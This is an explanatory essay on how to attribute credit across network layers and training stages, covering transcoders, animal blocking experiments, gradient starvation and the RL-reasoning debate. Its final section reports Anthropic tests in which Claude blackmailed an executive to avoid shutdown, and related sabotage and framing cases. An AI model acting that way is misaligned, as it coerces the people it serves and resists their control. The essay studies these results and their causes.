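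None of these scores shows that the network uses the information. The researcher trains the probe, and the later layers may ignore whatever it detects. The residual stream makes this easy to overlook, because what one layer writes stays in the total unless another layer cancels it. If the toy model had a third layer that added nothing, a probe placed after it would do as well as one placed after layer 2. To find out whether the network uses the information, the researcher has to intervene, for example by removing it and measuring the output.

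### Cross-layer transcoders

To trace how one step leads to the next, researchers build a replacement model, which swaps the MLPs for more readable parts, usually transcoders. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. Each feature is a unit that ideally represents one recognisable concept, such as Copenhagen.

A per-layer transcoder has separate features for each MLP. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

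This removes a lot of repetition. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a path of length 7 consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into layer 1. In one comparison, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 in length with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) argues that cross-layer features help distinguish new computation from information the network merely carries forward.

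That is an advantage if the later layers only repeat or amplify a concept, but if they compute something new from it, moving their work into layer 1 misplaces the credit. In the toy model, a single layer 1 feature could write 1 to the first layer's output and 2 to the second's, which would reproduce the network perfectly and give layer 1 all 3 units. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. Their per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph couldn't show.

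Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, explain that training can favour the shortcut because an early feature can write to later layers with little extra penalty. The order of fitting is not the reason, since all the features train together. The usual training penalty depends on the length of the vector that combines everything a feature writes. Leaving aside a function that flattens large penalties, two separate features that write 1 and 2 would have a total penalty of 1 + 2 = 3, while one feature that writes both would have a penalty of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. Some transcoders have a fixed number of active features instead of a penalty, and writing to more layers doesn't count towards that number.

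Lange and colleagues tested this on a small network they built by hand, so they knew how it worked. The network takes four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer outputs yes if both pairs differ. A per-layer transcoder and a cross-layer transcoder both reproduced the network perfectly, but none of the cross-layer transcoder's second-layer features ever activated. Instead, eight first-layer features formed a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to the answer. Ablating the only neuron in the network's second layer destroys the answer, so the cross-layer transcoder gave no credit to a layer that the answer depends on.

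Matching outputs therefore can't show that the credit is right. Per-layer transcoders can also assign credit wrongly, although they have fewer ways to do so because they model one step at a time. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a transcoder learned to imitate a simple absolute-value function. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature just for that input, even though the function has no special case for it.

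### Evidence from real models

In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained similarly had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In Google's Gemma 2, cross-layer features in the first two layers received nearly all the credit for the output, while per-layer features shared it fairly evenly across layers. The Gemma comparison is weaker evidence because its transcoders came from two projects and may have differed in other ways.

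The two tools can also suggest different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included late features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Pushing them in the negative direction made the model predict "selling" instead. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, and their absence suggested pure memorisation. They concede that the cross-layer account could be right and the per-layer one could include a step that the model doesn't perform, since nobody knows the true mechanism. The intervention makes that less likely, because it changed the original model's output in the way the per-layer account predicts.

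In a 2025 review of work at several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their collaborators reported that the number of active features generally rose with depth before dropping sharply in the last few layers, so early layers don't always have the most. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let a transcoder for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B distribute 360 active features per word or word fragment across the layers in any proportion. An equal split would have been 10 per layer.

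| Layer | Average number of active features |
|---|---|
| **3** | 13.8 |
| **16 (the highest)** | 14.4 |
| **36 (the last)** | 0.9 |

The middle layers were the hardest to reproduce, which explains their large share of the features. But layer 3 was easy to reproduce and got almost as many, and the last few layers got few even though most of them were not especially easy. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both exceptions to early features that write to later layers. So the bias probably extends beyond GPT-2, but it doesn't have to push most features into the first layer. Feature counts are only indirect evidence of this bias, because a layer with many active features can still have part of its work credited to an earlier one.

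The 2025 review found that cross-layer transcoders generally outperform per-layer ones, even with the same number of adjustable weights. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by ablating features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect, although predictions became much worse many layers downstream. This kind of test supports the links in the graph, but it can miss an intermediate step that the graph leaves out.

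### Possible remedies

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. In the toy model, the shortcut's total penalty would then be 3, the same as for two separate features. They had not tested this, but a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were spread across layers. It also can't help a transcoder that has no penalty. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would reduce the compute needed for training and prevent long shortcuts, but not short ones.

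Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the original layer's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. In his absolute-value example, this removed the false feature but left some other features slightly distorted. He presents the result as preliminary, and it concerns a single layer, not a shortcut across several.

Whichever transcoder a researcher uses, she can check a particular claim in the original network by leaving both layers in place and blocking only what the second reads from the first. The behaviour should break if the second layer builds on the first, but survive if both layers only reinforce the same concept. In the toy model, layer 2 would read 0 and add nothing, so the output would fall from 3 to 1. If layer 2 had always added 2, the output would have stayed at 3.

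## When the order of learning changes what is learned

Ablating two layers produces the same network in either order, but training on the same data in the opposite order can produce a different network. When it does, v(AB) has no definite value unless we specify whether A or B came first.

### Blocking in rats

Psychologists found a clear case in animals. Kamin, in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, a paper for a 1967 symposium, described hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. Now and then a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock. Rats that expect a shock stop pressing, so Kamin measured learning with a suppression ratio:

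suppression ratio = presses during the signal / (presses during the signal + presses in the three minutes before it)

A ratio of 0.50 means the signal has no effect, and 0 means the rat stops pressing completely. Kamin trained four groups differently and then tested each with the light alone.

| Training | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise and light together, 8 times, then noise 16 times | 0.25 |
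| Noise 16 times, then noise and light together, 8 times | 0.45 |
| Noise 24 times | 0.44 |

The two middle groups had the same 24 trials in opposite orders. Rats that started with the noise alone learned nothing measurable about the light, and reacted to it like rats that had never seen it paired with a shock. Kamin called this blocking. The noise already predicted the shock, so the light was redundant. The second group's ratio was higher than the first group's because four days passed between its last trial with the light and the test. That delay narrowed the difference between the two orders, so the table probably understates it.

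The rats noticed the light but didn't learn from it. When the light was first added to the noise, the median ratio across 153 animals rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so the change disturbed them a little.

Blocking also depended on when Kamin taught the rats that the noise had become harmless. It disappeared if he did this before introducing the light, but remained if he did it after the joint trials.

Blocking may depend on conditions that researchers don't fully understand. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate it. Seraganian (2022) replies in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* that features of their method, such as how noticeable the signals were, could explain the failures.

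### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

The Rescorla–Wagner model explains blocking with a single equation, which *How common is a common error term?* states as

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a cue and the outcome, and ΔV is its change on one trial. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome. The term in brackets, λ − ΣV, is the prediction error. The same error is used to update every cue on a trial, so when one cue already predicts the outcome, the error is small and the other cues gain little strength.

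Suppose λ is 1 and α × β is 0.2 for both cues. On the first noise trial the error is 1, so the noise gains 0.2. On the second the error is 0.8, so the noise gains 0.16. After 16 trials the noise's strength is 0.97 and the error is about 0.03. On the first trial with both light and noise, each cue therefore gains only about 0.006.

| | Strength of noise | Strength of light |
|---|---|---|
| **Noise first:** after 16 noise trials | 0.97 | 0 |
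| then 8 joint trials | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| **Joint trials first:** after 8 joint trials | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| then 16 noise trials | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The noise ends at the same strength in both orders, so an experimenter who tested only the noise would miss the difference.

Let A be the noise trials, B the joint trials and v the final strength of the light. Then v(none) and v(A) are 0, and v(B) is 0.49. If B comes first, v(AB) is also 0.49 and the interaction is zero. If A comes first, v(AB) is 0.01 and the interaction is −0.48. In earlier examples, a negative interaction meant that either cause could produce some of the other's effect. Here, a rat learns nothing about the light from the noise trials, but if it has them first, it learns little about the light from the joint trials.

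The same trial can strengthen or weaken a cue, depending on what the rat has already learned. One joint trial of the noise and the light raises the light's strength by 0.2 in a naive rat, but by almost nothing in a rat that has learned about the noise. If a rat has learned about the noise and the light separately, so that each has a strength of 1, the two together predict twice the actual outcome. The error is then −1, and the light loses 0.2. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment by Rescorla that found this weakening, known as overexpectation.

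The rule misses some other effects of order. Animals exposed to a cue many times with no outcome are slower to learn about it later. The rule can't produce this effect, because the error is zero when there is no outcome and none is expected, so the early exposure changes nothing. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, list this among the rule's known failures. The rule also predicts that a blocked cue ends up with no strength, which makes it hard to explain why animals in *The fate of redundant cues* responded more strongly to a blocked cue than to one that the outcome followed only half the time.

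### Gradient starvation

Neural networks can also neglect a useful feature because another one has already reduced the error. Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. With the usual loss for classification, the gradient an example contributes at the network's output shrinks as the network becomes more confident of the right class. With two classes, its size is 0.5 at 50% confidence and 0.03 at 97%. A feature that the network learns quickly therefore leaves little gradient for learning the others.

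*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. In its demonstration, the training photographs of cats and dogs could be told apart by brightness alone. The network failed to learn whiskers and body shapes, although the photographs still showed them.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simpler example, in which a network has to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the groups, it used only the horizontal coordinate, and longer training didn't change this. The paper also proves that, with two classes and two coupled features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof applies to very wide networks, which behave almost linearly in their weights. The paper proposes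 penalising large outputs instead of large weights, which keeps the network from becoming so confident about one feature that the others get no gradient.

This effect is closer to overshadowing than to blocking. In overshadowing, an animal given a strong and a weak cue together learns mostly about the strong one. Similarly, both features here are present from the start and the stronger one dominates, whereas in Kamin's blocking experiment the noise came first. The theorem doesn't depend on order, because its loss has a single minimum, which full training reaches from any starting weights. A true counterpart to blocking would require training a network on one feature alone before introducing the other.

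### Code before arithmetic

Earlier training can also help later learning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) pretrained one small language model on web text and another on code, neither of which included their arithmetic exercises. They then gave both models the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The exercises included multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying, which the 200 test problems required.

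| | Solved before arithmetic training | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained on web text** | 0 of 200 | 26 of 200 |
| **Pretrained on code** | 0 of 200 | 130 of 200 |

Code alone produced no correct answers, but it made the arithmetic training far more effective than web text did. An investigator who looked only at the arithmetic phase would miss this, even with an accurate method. Jason Lee and colleagues used one called MAGIC, which works backwards through the training steps to estimate how removing each block of text would change the model's error on the test problems. They checked the estimates by removing random sets of blocks and retraining. Over short stretches of the arithmetic phase, the predicted and measured effects had rank correlations of 0.995 and 0.996 in the two models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

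Both the estimates and the checks started from a saved copy of the model that had already finished pretraining. For a block b, they measured

effect of b = error(saved model, arithmetic data without b) − error(saved model, all arithmetic data)

Both terms use the same saved model, so the method can't credit any of the difference to pretraining. It could rank the arithmetic data almost perfectly and still give code no credit for the extra 104 problems. The arithmetic data included sums written as lines of code, but removing these did no more damage than removing random blocks. Someone could easily conclude from this that code had nothing to do with the skill.

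Extending the method to cover a whole training run didn't work. In a similar model trained on text and arithmetic together, many of the scores grew too large for the computer to represent. A version that limited their growth produced scores that correlated at only about 0.2 with the results of retraining.

Much of the gap between the two models was a difference in learning speed. Another test continued training each model for 600 steps from just before its accuracy took off, with some random blocks removed. The model pretrained on code then averaged 160.5 correct answers, and the other averaged 129.5. The study didn't train a model on arithmetic before code, so it shows that the earlier phase mattered but not what reversing the phases would do.

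### A benefit that appears two stages later

Moving the same data to a different point in training tests the effect of order more directly. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained models on general web text, then on texts about music, then on texts about chemistry. They varied how much of the music data they also mixed into the first stage.

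When the music stage continued until the models stopped improving, early exposure barely affected performance on music. After the chemistry stage, however, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music. An investigator would therefore give early exposure almost no credit if they measured v after the music stage, but a substantial share if they measured it after the chemistry stage.

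Those models had seen more music data in total, so the team ran a second version in which each model saw every music text once, in either the first stage or the second. Moving texts to the first stage made the models worse at music right after the second stage but better at it after the third. Which schedule is better therefore depends on when the developer tests the model. The move changed the mixture as well as the timing, since the models saw the early texts mixed with web text and the later ones on their own.

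Feng and colleagues explain the result with a simple network in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, w1 × w2. The gradient for w1 is proportional to w2, and the gradient for w2 is proportional to w1. If both are zero when the music stage begins, neither can change, so the network can't develop a feature that only music needs. It has to adjust features that music shares with other subjects, and training on chemistry later overwrites those changes. Early exposure to music gives the music feature nonzero weights to start from. In a real network few weights are exactly zero, so a missing feature is more likely to be slow to learn than impossible to learn.

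The experiments used models with up to 1 billion parameters, and the last stage used only supervised fine-tuning. The team also cites work that found safety measures in pretraining have more effect the earlier they begin.

Order may also change which parts of a network perform a task. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) taught small transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Some models saw the two tasks equally often, while others started with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an equal mix. All 100 models with the staggered schedule learned to handle new strings, but only 22 of 100 with the equal mix did. In those 22, ablating the second layer's attention heads reduced average accuracy to 52% on one task and 43% on the other. In the staggered models, the same ablation reduced average accuracy to 2%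 on one task and left it at 99% on the other. A researcher relying on ablation would therefore credit these heads with both skills in the equal-mix models but only one in the staggered models. However, the staggered models saw one task about 70% of the time overall, so the schedules differed in the total mix of tasks as well as their order.

### When pretraining leaves a trace

The same two datasets in the same order can interact strongly in one network and not at all in another. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse another network in which each feature's coefficient comes from products of weights. When many solutions fit the fine-tuning data equally well, training settles on the one with the lowest total cost. Pretraining can make some features cheaper to use than others. For some starting weights, the cost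 of using a feature is

cost = (coefficient after fine-tuning)² / (size of its coefficient after pretraining)

Suppose two features are interchangeable in the fine-tuning data and their coefficients must add up to 1. If their coefficients after pretraining were 4 and 1, the solution with the smallest penalty gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With very large starting weights, the penalty is proportional to the square of the new coefficient, so each feature gets 0.5 regardless of its coefficient after pretraining.

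In the split of 0.8 and 0.2, the familiar feature gets the larger coefficient because the network can relearn it more easily. The result resembles partial blocking, but the familiar feature doesn't reduce the prediction error here, because the theory resets the network's output to zero before fine-tuning.

With other starting weights, the network ignores pretraining and prefers solutions with few features, or shows some of that preference while reusing some features from pretraining. Anguita and colleagues prove that no starting weights produce both effects in full. They also pretrained an image classifier on 98 kinds of image and fine-tuned it on two others. Changing the scale of the weights affected its accuracy broadly as the theory predicts, although they didn't control how many features the two tasks shared.

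### Influence that changes during training

A joint trial could strengthen or weaken a rat's response to the light, depending on what the rat already knew. Similarly, an example can help a network at one point in training and harm it at another. Standard influence scores don't capture this change because they are based on the assumption that the order of the data makes no difference. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead measured influence at many points during training.

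Their simplest network learned the properties of various animals and plants, telling animals from plants first and mammals from birds later. In the first stage, the example "dog" reduced the network's error on "sparrow", because both are animals. In the second stage, it increased that error, because the network now had to treat mammals and birds differently. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the reversal. Leaving out an example for only a short period had the largest effect when the example's measured influence was at its peak. The researchers found a similar reversal in public language models, where opening brackets at first helped the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa, but later hindered it.

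A score that adds up influence over the whole run can hide such a change. If "dog" lowers an error by 3 units early on and raises it by 3 later, its total is zero, the same as for an example that never mattered. That total is reasonable for deciding whether to drop the example entirely, but not for deciding when to show it. Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues therefore propose attributing a behaviour to particular data in a particular period.

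### Credit rules for games with an order

Game theorists have studied how to divide the payoff in games where it depends on the order in which the players arrive. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) calls these generalised cooperative games, and notes that they reduce to ordinary games if order makes no difference. If the players are two causes, A and B, their credits add up to the average of the payoffs for "A then B" and "B then A".

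Nowak and Radzik's rule for dividing a game's payoff always places the newcomer at the end of the sequence. In 1999 Sánchez and Bergantiños proposed inserting the newcomer at every possible position and averaging the changes in payoff. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) compares the two rules in a three-player game that pays 1 if all the players arrive in one particular order and nothing otherwise. There are six possible orders, so the average payoff is 1/6. Nowak and Radzik's rule gives all of it to the last player in the winning order, while Sánchez and Bergantiños's rule gives each player 1/18.

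Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, use a convenient shortcut for the second rule: average v(S) over the possible orders of S, then calculate the ordinary Shapley value. They also split each credit by position. They designed their method for the order of items in an input, such as a patient's medical record, but the same arithmetic works for the rats. These are the credits for the final strength of the light:

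| | Placed first | Placed second | Average (Sánchez–Bergantiños) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noise trials** | −0.24 | 0 | −0.12 |
| **Joint trials** | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Nowak and Radzik's rule gives the noise trials zero credit because adding them at the end never changes the strength of the light. Sánchez and Bergantiños's rule also includes their effect at the beginning, where they cause the blocking, so it gives them negative credit. The second rule is more informative for blocking.

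However, its credits add up to 0.25, and no rat in the model ends with that strength. The credits by position add up to the actual outcomes, which are −0.24 + 0.25 = 0.01 when the noise comes first and 0.49 + 0 = 0.49 when the joint trials come first. With three or more causes, the sums can differ from the outcomes, because each credit is then an average over the positions of the other causes.

Splitting the credit by position separates what a cause contributes on average from what it contributes by coming early or late, but it can't show why the position matters. The noise trials would get the same −0.24 if they had only tired the rats before the light appeared. The method still divides each interaction by convention, as the Shapley value does.

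For training stages, the practical obstacle is the number of models to train. Two stages require five values, three require 16 and four require 65, and nearly every value requires another training run. The average also includes orders that nobody would use. Averaging over the two orders of pretraining and fine-tuning, for example, would give half the weight to a model fine-tuned before it was pretrained.

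## Whether a behaviour comes from pretraining or fine-tuning

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version measures fine-tuning's last-in credit, but it provides only two of the four values, which is too few to show whether the two stages interact.

### Two models for four values

Suppose an investigator suspects that some pretraining text, P, and some fine-tuning data, F, taught a chatbot to give way to mistaken users. She can measure v(P) on the base model and v(PF) on the finished chatbot. To get v(none) and v(F), she needs a second base model, pretrained on ordinary text instead of P, which she measures before and after the same fine-tuning.

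If the base model gives way on 10% of questions, the chatbot gives way on 60%, and v(none) is zero, the missing value could still be almost anything.

| v(F): same fine-tuning, ordinary pretraining | Last-in credit of fine-tuning | Last-in credit of P | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 points | 60 points | +50 |
| 50% | 50 points | 10 points | 0 |
| 60% | 50 points | 0 points | −10 |

The before-and-after comparison credits fine-tuning with 50 points in every row. But filtering P out of the pretraining text would end the habit in the top row, reduce it from 60% to 50% in the middle row, and make no difference in the bottom row.

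Gupta and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in their July study. Four of the five base models changed their answers on only about 0.2% to 4% as many pairs of prompts as their post-trained versions did. Post-training therefore gets a large last-in credit, but v(none) and v(F) remain unknown. The fifth base model, from the Qwen family, was an outlier. Its developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it, so it doesn't cleanly show how a model behaves without post-training.

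Comparing a model's internal parts before and after post-training can divide the credit differently from comparing its behaviour. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) ranked the attention heads behind sycophantic agreement in Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained version. The two models shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. Post-training left the late heads almost unchanged and amplified the parts that carry the user's stated opinion. A modest boost to an existing mechanism can change an answer from right to wrong, so this result is compatible with the large change in behaviour.

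### How hard to search the base model

Even v(P) depends on how the researcher tests the base model. A base model may be able to do something but rarely do it on the first try. A better prompt or more attempts will then raise its score, and if the fine-tuned model's score rises less, credit moves from fine-tuning to pretraining.

Much of the recent dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models to reason turns on this choice. In the kind of training at issue, a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or programming problems and rewards the correct ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

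chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 99% chance in 256. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per attempt to 50%, the chance of solving the problem rises by 48 percentage points with one attempt and by less than 1 point with 256.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but worse with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. A base model can do better with many attempts because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so the trained model can no longer solve some problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities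 come from the base model and don't exceed its limits.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Difference | Base score as a share of the trained model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 9.5 | 52% |
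| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 8.4 | 79% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 4.6 | 92% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | −0.2 | 100% |

Reinforcement learning gets credit for almost half of the trained model's score when one attempt is allowed, but for none of it when 256 are allowed. Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. The one-attempt result matters to a student who asks for one answer, while the 256-attempt result matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the base model can reach a solution at all.

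More attempts don't always give a more accurate picture of the base model. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. v(none) would then also be 100%, so pretraining would get no credit either. Lucky guesses matter well before that point. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for luck, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, an easier benchmark, and for five of six from AIME, leaving out one ambiguous case.

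*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It had failed them when it always chose the most likely next word, but a single random attempt solved 23.5% of them on average, so it was already close to solving many of them. The paper accepts that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

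#### A single opening word

Prompting can shift credit in the same way. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen3 model typically began its answers with "Alright". Siyu Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word and write the rest by itself. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The opening word alone raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%, about 35% of that gain.

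That figure is fragile. Forcing the opening "Alright, I" recovered only 17% of the gain, and the base model's accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

The team also let the trained model choose the next word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. These replacements included the opening word, and the later ones added 5.2 points beyond its effect, or 56% of the gain. This order gives the opening first-in credit and the later choices last-in credit. Zhang and colleagues note that the benefit of the later choices may include an interaction with the opening, and warn against adding recovery rates as if they were independent contributions.

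Crediting pretraining with the 35% would also be premature. The base model wrote everything after "Alright", but the researchers knew to try that word because they had seen the trained model use it. In the extreme case, a prompt could contain the whole solution, and the base model would score well just by copying it. An elicitation test is therefore more informative when the researcher can find the prompt without consulting the fine-tuned model.

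#### Controlling the pretraining

None of these studies controlled what the base model had learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, by pretraining 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems.

In one experiment, the pretraining problems took 2 to 10 operations to solve. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved accuracy when the model had one attempt but not when it had 128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On problems longer than those in pretraining, reinforcement learning with practice problems of 11 to 14 operations also improved accuracy with 128 attempts, by up to 42 points. Charlie Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides of the dispute had tested problems of different difficulty. Reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more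 reliable on problems the base model can already solve, but it can extend the range of problems the model can solve when the practice problems are just beyond that range.

Another experiment used problems in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. The researchers kept the reinforcement learning the same and varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple problems in the second setting. When the share was 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to produce the skill in that setting. When it was 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. Someone comparing the 1% model before and after reinforcement learning would credit reinforcement learning with a gain that also depended on a small amount of pretraining text.

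The models were tiny and the task was artificial, so the 1% threshold may not apply elsewhere. But the dependence on the base model matches a February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, which calls the debate unresolved and says reinforcement learning may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the base model can do.

### Why Claude blackmailed an executive

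In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email and learned that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude blackmailed him in 96% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Nobody had intended this behaviour, and Anthropic had to explain it.

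Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three explanations:

- **Bad incentives:** Anthropic's training in good behaviour accidentally rewarded this kind of conduct.
- **A side effect:** Other training, such as training for capabilities, generalised badly.
- **A gap:** Safety training didn't teach Claude how to act in such situations, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

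They think the behaviour is largely due to a gap between the training and the test. The great majority of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour consisted of ordinary chats without tools, whereas the test has Claude act as an agent. They suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it would expect an AI in such a story to.

#### The evidence for each explanation

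One test changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse under other names, although its rate of misconduct was still fairly high under its own name. This fits the view that safety training had shaped a character called Claude and had less influence outside that role. But the test can't show whether the behaviour outside the role came from pretraining or from some other part of the later training.

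Another group of experiments improved the safety data. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests (blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime). Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's replies in these examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

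The researchers also changed what the model learned before fine-tuning. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs, then gave it ordinary chat training. With a large, well-made set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

To test the other two explanations, researchers trained a small Claude model with reinforcement learning, and its behaviour improved even without the special documents. If this training had caused the problem, the behaviour should have got worse. But the training used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so the result is better evidence against bad incentives than against a side effect of capability training. A direct test of the side effect would remove the capability training and measure the blackmail rate again.

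#### One explanation with two causes

In the explanation Anthropic prefers, the behaviour requires both a pretraining habit and a gap in safety training. Claude might not have behaved this way if it had learned different expectations about AI from its pretraining text, or if safety training had covered these situations.

News coverage tended to report only the pretraining half of the explanation. The Next Web's headline blames stories about evil AI, and the article quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The article adds that this explanation may be incomplete, but it doesn't mention the missing safety training. A headline blaming Anthropic for training an agent mostly on chats would have been equally accurate.

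The measured rates do not justify naming only one cause. Better safety data removed 86% of the misbehaviour in one experiment (from 22% to 3%), and the documents removed 71% of the blackmail in another (from 65% to 19%). The experiments used different tests and starting points, so combining these percentages is only an illustration. But if both percentages held for one model and one test, and each remedy had removed one of the causes, the interaction between the causes would account for at least 100 − 14 − 29 = 57% of the original rate. The causes would be strongly complementary, and there would be no correct way to split the blame between them.

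#### Whether a successful remedy shows the origin

Neither remedy removed a suspected cause. The model had already read the bad stories in pretraining, and the good ones didn't erase them. Stories about admirable AIs might reduce blackmail whether it came from science fiction, badly designed rewards or something else, so their success doesn't show which of these caused it.

One dataset contained only chats in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, so it didn't cover the missing situations, in which the AI itself acts with tools. Yet 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of it worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

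A more specific test added tool definitions to harmlessness exercises and made the instructions to the model more varied, while keeping the users' requests the same. The model's behaviour then improved somewhat faster during reinforcement learning. This supports the gap explanation more directly, although the effect was small. Testing the pretraining half of the explanation requires a model trained without the suspicious text, which is expensive to produce.

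#### The step credited with a 19-fold reduction

Anthropic wrote the advice dataset in six steps. It divided the constitution into sections, invented scenarios, drafted the users' questions, revised them, drafted Claude's replies, and rewrote the replies to match the constitution more closely. Without the last step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues say that this step alone accounts for a "19x reduction", so the full process must have produced a rate of about 1%.

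This is last-in credit, which measures each step by how much less the rate falls when only that step is left out. If the rate before training was 22%, the full process cut it by 21 points and the process without rewriting cut it by 3, so rewriting gets 18 points. Revising the questions gets only 1 point, because leaving it out raised the final rate from 1% to 2%. Without drafting questions, however, Anthropic would have had no dataset, so that step would get all 21 points. Rewriting was clearly valuable, but its 18 points don't limit how much credit the other steps can get.

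The factor of 19 is also less certain than it looks because its denominator is very small. The difference between 1% and 2% is within the error bars. If the true rate for the full process were 2%, the reduction would be 9.5-fold.

#### A claim of positive interaction

Kutasov and colleagues also write that training on the constitutional documents "interacts positively with RL". They measured models trained with and without the documents, before and after reinforcement learning (RL), and this crossed design can test for an interaction. If there is one, the gap between the two models should change during RL. Their finding that the documents' benefit survives RL does not by itself establish such a change. Their remark that the improvements from different methods "stack on top of each other" would also be true if the effects were purely additive.

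### Two base models and two instruction sets

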